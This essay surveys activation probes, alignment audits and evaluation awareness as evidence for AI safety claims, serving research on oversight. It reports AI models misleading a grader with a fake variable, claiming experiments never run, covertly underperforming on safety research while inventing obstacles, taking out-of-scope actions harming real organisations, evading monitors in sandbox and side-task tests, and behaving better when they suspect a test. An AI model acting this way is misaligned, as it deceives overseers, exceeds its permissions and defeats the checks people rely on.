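An AI agent may work for hours, running commands and reading their results, and only part of the session may be harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for this setting at the company Reflection AI. The Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 weights and reads one layer of Beam, a model with 501 billion weights. It updates a running summary of 128 numbers at every token, so each score also reflects earlier tokens.

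The researchers divided sessions into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks. They compared it with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. They set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of a separate set of harmless sessions.

| Test | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
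| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions with harmful content detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's main advantage is locating harm within a session. The two monitors were about equally good at detecting that a session contained harm. Location matters if the system is to interrupt an attack and let harmless work continue. The probe's timing was imperfect. Among 2,828 harmful sessions, it first raised an alarm before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865, raised it later in 795, and raised none in 168.

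The comparison doesn't show that activations are better evidence than text. Kimi K3 read each chunk only once, whereas the probe was trained on labels that another language model produced through a long series of questions. A fairer comparison would be with a text classifier trained on the same million chunks.

False alarms would also be a problem. The result for ordinary coding sessions is much better than the 5.4%, but it would still mean 5,600 interruptions per million sessions. OpenAI, which has used activation classifiers against cyber misuse since GPT-5.6, warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may pause legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

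The probe needs little computation but still slows the server. With 64 simultaneous users on four GPUs, it reduced output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth GPU cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the operator has to pay for that GPU.

OpenAI also uses probes to monitor agents inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the probes as the first layer, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. Catching a model that deceives its users or developers is a different task from catching a user who asks for something harmful, so good results on one don't establish success on the other.

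### Unfamiliar inputs, labels and updates

No method in the DeepMind tests was best on every type of input. Even the probe that handled long prompts well missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although its training data included such conversations. Alfano and colleagues' probe also did worse on real data than on simulated data. At a stricter setting, meant to flag only 1% of harmless sessions, it detected 92.1% of the harmful sessions they had simulated but 72.7% of the real ones.

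A probe also depends on the people or models that label its examples. The Iris probe improved steadily as the number of labelled chunks rose to about a million, so detecting a new type of misuse could require many new labelled examples. The labels contain mistakes too. The researchers read chunks that the probe had flagged but that were labelled harmless, from sessions that also contained harmful chunks, and many seemed harmful. Some of the measured false alarms may therefore be correct detections.

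Updating a model can make a probe useless even if the model's behaviour stays the same, a weakness that filters reading only text don't have. The behaviour would stay the same, for example, if the residual stream and its matrices all rotated together. Suppose a probe has w = (1, 0) and the model represents a harmful request as (3, 0), which gives a score of 3. After a quarter turn, the same request would become (0, 3) and the probe's score would be 0. Real updates are unlikely to be this simple, but *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that a monitor is tied to one version of a model and that earlier work had not systematically tested old probes on new versions.

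Deliberate attacks are a further difficulty. Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam, and estimated that their probe would have reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can do so.

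### Does a monitor show any understanding of the model?

Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research and compares what they detect to Claude's "gut intuitions". The probes count as mechanistic interpretability under the loosest technical definition, which covers any study of weights or activations. Monitoring is also one of the field's practical aims, and a pragmatist can point out that these probes are useful in real products, while few detailed circuit explanations are.

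By the strictest definition, these probes don't qualify as mechanistic interpretability, because researchers trained them to separate labelled examples without having to find out how the model computes what the probe reads or whether the model uses it. The accuracy figures show that activations differ between requests labelled harmful and harmless, and topic or wording could partly explain the difference. They don't show that Claude has judged a request to be harmful, as the phrase "gut intuitions" suggests.

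*Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, asks whether its author's own probes partly recover evidence that is already in the text. The probes predicted how risky an agent's next action was with about 90% accuracy. The post proposes that probes should catch failures that existing monitors miss, a higher standard than extracting a signal. Anthropic's probe and classifier made different mistakes, which is some evidence that a probe can add information, though the probe also had the advantage of reading a larger model's activations.

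The better probes are also harder to understand. A linear probe has a single direction that researchers can examine, while the Iris probe is a small neural network that would itself need explaining. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a program that writes and improves code with a language model, to try about 2,500 probe designs. It arrived at versions of MultiMax on its own, but its later programs contained puzzling comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers attribute to a prompt that asked for crazy ideas.

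*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* uses the example of deception probes to argue that doing without a mechanistic explanation only postpones the work. Developers can use the probe sooner, but they have to do more to validate it. Validation is often manageable for misuse, because people can read a conversation and decide whether the probe was right to flag it. Some failures are also easy to explain without studying the model. The averaged probe missed long attacks because of its formula, and changing the formula fixed most of the problem. But the formula doesn't explain why the improved probe still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks. To find out, researchers would have to know what the probe responds to in Gemini's activations and why that signal is weaker or absent in those conversations.

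## How far can internal evidence support a claim that a model is safe?

When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), each test checks whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. But users will give the model inputs that no tester tried. The weights determine its responses to those inputs too, so evidence from inside a model could in principle support broader claims than tests can.

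How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. The table lists four claims, roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | What it takes to support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| We found this harmful process | One clear case, and an intervention that changes the behaviour as predicted | Evidence that the reading was false or that the model doesn't use what it shows |
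| This known process was not active in these tests | A detector that rarely misses the process, applied to every test | One test in which the detector missed it |
| No such process exists in the model | A full account of what the weights can do, or a search that almost never misses | One input that sets the process off |
| The model will behave safely in use | Knowledge of the inputs, tools and safeguards it will have, as well as of the model | One serious harmful act |

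One example can show that a model has a fault, but the model may still have a fault after any number of clean examples, because the input that triggers it may not be among them. Ruling out a fault requires something that covers every input, such as a proof. Researchers have such proofs for toy models but not for any complete language model.

Whether a model is safe to use doesn't depend entirely on whether it contains a harmful process. A product's filters might block the results of such a process, and a model without one might still delete files by mistake. A developer who can't rule out a harmful process can therefore still argue that safeguards would limit the damage.

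Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines both kinds of argument. One of its main claims is that unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models and of adversarially designed training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment, which includes the evidence from internals. Separate claims cover how well monitoring and other measures would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic does not assert in any of its main claims that no harmful process exists.

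### Audits of models with planted flaws

To learn how often an audit misses a flaw, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. The best-studied example is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that its training text included documents about an invented Oxford paper listing 52 such errors, such as rewarding chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

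In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams of researchers found the model's hidden objective. The fourth was the only team without access to the weights and training data. Later that year, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents. A single agent found the root cause in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%.

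Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences, would help. They used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the earlier exercise. To succeed, the auditor's report had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented errors, not just list the habits.

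Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to any training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read NLA descriptions that linked this to "known reward model biases". Unlike sparse autoencoders, NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. The NLAs did not significantly change the number of habits the agents found, so their main contribution was to help the agents connect habits they had already noticed.

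A simple text search sometimes did just as well. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often found the invented paper almost at once by searching for "reward model", and adding an NLA did not help. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from later training and looked mainly there.

The test also gave the NLA an advantage, because the researchers trained it on a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never the idea behind them. Someone auditing a new model for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to read.

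Individual NLA statements are also weak evidence. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested what happens when an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B starts training from false descriptions of text instead of reasonable ones. After the full training, it explained 68% of the variance in the activations, close to the 70% for a normal one, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. The model was small and dated, and the training set was also small. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 does better, but only 64% of its claims about the general theme of a text are plausible, and only 24% of its claims about specific details.

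### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that 10% of models have a certain kind of flaw, and that an audit finds 60% of planted flaws and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have the flaw. The audit catches 60 of them and passes the other 40, along with the 900 sound models. The chance that a model has the flaw after a clean audit is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

A clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 10% to 4.3%, while a positive result raises it to 100% if the audit never raises false alarms. Real audits do raise them, and if this one wrongly flagged 5% of sound models, a positive result would mean only a 57% chance of a flaw. But the auditors could investigate the alarm, for instance by suppressing the suspected process and seeing whether the behaviour stops, whereas they would have nothing to follow up if the audit missed a flaw.

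The next table repeats the calculation for other detection rates, again assuming no false alarms. Bricken and colleagues measured the first two rates.

| Share of flaws the audit finds | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A second audit with the same 60% detection rate would lower the 4.3% figure to 1.7% if its misses were unrelated to those of the first. If both audits missed the same flaws, the figure would stay at 4.3%. This is one reason to combine methods that work differently, such as an NLA and a search of the training data.

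High detection rates are also hard to demonstrate. Reducing the probability that a model has a flaw from 10% to 0.1% requires an audit that finds about 99.1% of flaws. To show that detection rate with 95% confidence, researchers would need the method to succeed on about 330 model organisms in a row, each with an independently chosen flaw, but the results above come from one model organism.

Even a long series of successes would be evidence only about planted flaws, and natural ones may be harder to find. A planted flaw can be described in words from the start, and the Haiku model's training documents described its flaw explicitly. A flaw that arises in ordinary training may have no name. It may be linked to something useful, such as persistence in difficult tasks, or appear only in rare circumstances. Auditors of a model organism also know that there is something to find. And if a developer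 keeps correcting whatever its monitors catch, the remaining flaws will tend to be the ones they miss.

Some natural flaws will be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to hide them. The faulty training data that made early versions of Opus 4.6 reply in Russian left signs throughout the NLA descriptions. But if the audit in the example found only 20% of natural flaws, a clean result would lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 8.2%, which would hardly justify a change of plan.

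Behavioural tests have a similar limit. Anthropic ran about 4,100 automated investigations of Claude Mythos 5.1. If a behaviour appeared in none of them, and the investigations were independent, we could be 95% confident that its rate in similar situations was below about 1 in 1,400. That bound would still allow up to about 730 cases in a million similar sessions, and it doesn't apply to situations unlike the ones tested.

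### White-box findings in frontier models

Internal evidence has a good record of supporting the easiest of the four claims, that a particular process is present. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its written reasoning didn't mention deception, but the NLA descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

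By September, such checks had become routine. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts with an NLA and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", though it had no way to run code in that session. The NLA descriptions at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". In other transcripts, the model left out a caveat it internally treated as important, or presented an action as approved by the user when it was not. Sometimes it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action when the readings suggested it had already decided.

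Anthropic concluded that none of this indicated significant misalignment and that earlier models had shown similar problems. The findings help diagnose the problems but can't show how common they are, because most of the transcripts were ones Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The activations came from an early snapshot of the model rather than the released version. Anthropic also warns that "a sufficiently clever model" could fool its assessments.

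The Jacobian lens has produced comparable results. In alignment tests described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens showed signs of manipulation and panic that weren't explicit in the models' outputs. When applied to the model trained to exploit reward models, it returned the words "reward" and "bias".

In some tests the lens also showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggest that the model recognised an artificial scenario. When the researchers ablated these representations, the model sometimes revealed malicious tendencies that it had not shown before. This internal evidence showed that the model's good behaviour in the test had depended partly on recognising that the scenario was artificial. It still doesn't establish how the model would behave in a real situation, since removing the idea "this is fake" from its activations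 is not quite the same as giving it a scenario it believes is real.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness can undermine any claim based on tests, including tests that use internals. If a harmful process becomes active only when a model classifies a situation as real, even a perfect detector will find nothing during a test that the model has classified as a test.

In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, 2025). At that time, researchers mostly detected such awareness from models' written remarks that they might be in a test.

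Readings of activations suggest that models often suspect they are being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled Opus 4.6's activations on 16 evaluations and found signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on ten of them. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a rate of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. In a sample of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

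The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's white-box analysis found Mythos Preview privately considering that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding directions in the model's activations, the model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, though the effect was not enormous, according to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of intervention increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

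The newest figures are higher still, although Anthropic defines them differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

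| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure awareness but objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Confusing wording and incomplete results also make it hard to tell how common the awareness really is.

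Without the missing estimate of how awareness affected misbehaviour, the same 43% figure is consistent with very different rates of misbehaviour in real use. Suppose an audit has 1,000 transcripts, of which 430 were shaped by evaluation awareness and 10 contain misbehaviour. If awareness made no difference to misbehaviour, the best estimate for similar real situations would be 1%. If it stopped the model from misbehaving in a tenth of the 430, the estimate would be 53 in 1,000, or 5.3%. If it caused 8 of the 10 bad cases, the estimate would be 0.2%.

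Other experiments show that awareness of being tested can change behaviour in either direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a test that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same weights, so the result gives some reason to worry that the audit made Mythos 5.2 look better than it is.

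Google DeepMind researchers, by contrast, found that recognising an artificial scenario didn't reliably improve Gemini's behaviour, as Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* recounts. When Gemini treated the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge, it behaved less ethically, and in one case its reasoning identified blackmail as the solution.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares OpenAI agents' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective or a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The models that most often stated a wrong objective had the largest gaps. A measure of evaluation awareness would therefore be more informative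 if it also recorded what the model believed the test was for.

A model can also be wrong about what is at stake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the exercise, left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic has since added a measure of how readily its models do serious harm after concluding that a situation isn't real. On this measure, Mythos 5 was much more prone to such harm than Mythos 5.1.

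In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It based the change on how models behaved in those tests rather than on examining their internals. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk is still low for Mythos 5.2, but thinks such ratings rest on "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data without specifying in advance what result would change the rating.

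### Why demand for internal evidence is growing

Black-box evidence is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where the institute told models to break out of weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute doesn't think other methods, including those based on internals, can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

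Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 support the same conclusion. In one, the model had to complete a harmful side task during ordinary work without arousing a monitor's suspicion. It succeeded in about 25% of attempts when the monitor couldn't see its reasoning and in 16–17% when it could, so visible reasoning helped the monitor only somewhat. The model did about equally well when it wrote no extended reasoning.

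An OpenAI finding shows what an explanation of a model's internals could add. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

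OpenAI measured the gap without looking inside the model, by varying its descriptions of the tasks. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts from the model, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Without knowing the cause, a developer can train against the behaviour but can't easily tell whether the training has removed the problem or taught the model to hide it better. An internal explanation that held up under intervention would help the developer tell which had happened.

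### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, which would reveal flaws such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worried most that AI would become very powerful before the scan was ready.

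The following month, Neel Nanda replied to such hopes in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He expected neither interpretability nor black-box methods to provide highly reliable safeguards against a deceptive system much more capable than people. Current tools make errors in capturing a model's internals, and failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He still wanted developers to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because a deceptive model would then have to get past all of them.

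The two positions are partly compatible, because a method could detect most problems and still miss the deception that matters most. A method that found 60% of flaws would detect "most" of them, but in the earlier example, a clean result would still leave a 4.3% chance of a flaw.

Anthropic's deadline has not passed, but the published evidence falls short of its goal. The company now uses model internals in its pre-release audits, which is progress since early 2025, and these audits have found problems that the models' words didn't reveal. The audits haven't been shown to find most problems, and the best-known test used a single planted flaw. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay is short, but it fits his earlier worry that capabilities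 could outrun safety work.

The evidence so far favours Nanda's position. His team has since given up complete reverse engineering as its goal, and audits of frontier models have mostly used internal readings to generate hypotheses, which is how he sees the J-lens. The strongest evidence for Amodei's position is that some of these hypotheses passed causal tests. For example, misbehaviour appeared when researchers ablated the representations of "fake" and "fictional". A longer record of finding naturally occurring flaws before they caused trouble would make his case much stronger.

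### What outside auditors can see

Most of the evidence from inside closed models comes from the companies that built them. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, assessed Claude Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before the model's release, under an unpaid agreement. It relied on API access, which lets a tester send prompts and read replies, and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR used much more internal information for a separate report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

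API access is enough for many behavioural tests, but the 2025 audit suggests that auditors sometimes need more. Of the four teams, only the one limited to API access failed. That could be chance, and the other three had the training data as well as the weights, so access to the weights may not explain the difference. A developer worried about theft could keep the weights on its own machines and let auditors run their tools there.

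Rules and commitments do more to secure disclosure than this sort of access. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but it doesn't require an outside audit. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for independent evaluators in many cases and asks companies to give some of them access to a model's written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

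In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. Hiring an auditor doesn't guarantee that the auditor can record a model's activations. Without activations, an outsider could repeat the test in which one added line cut Fable 5.2's cheating, but couldn't check whether awareness of a test shaped 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts.
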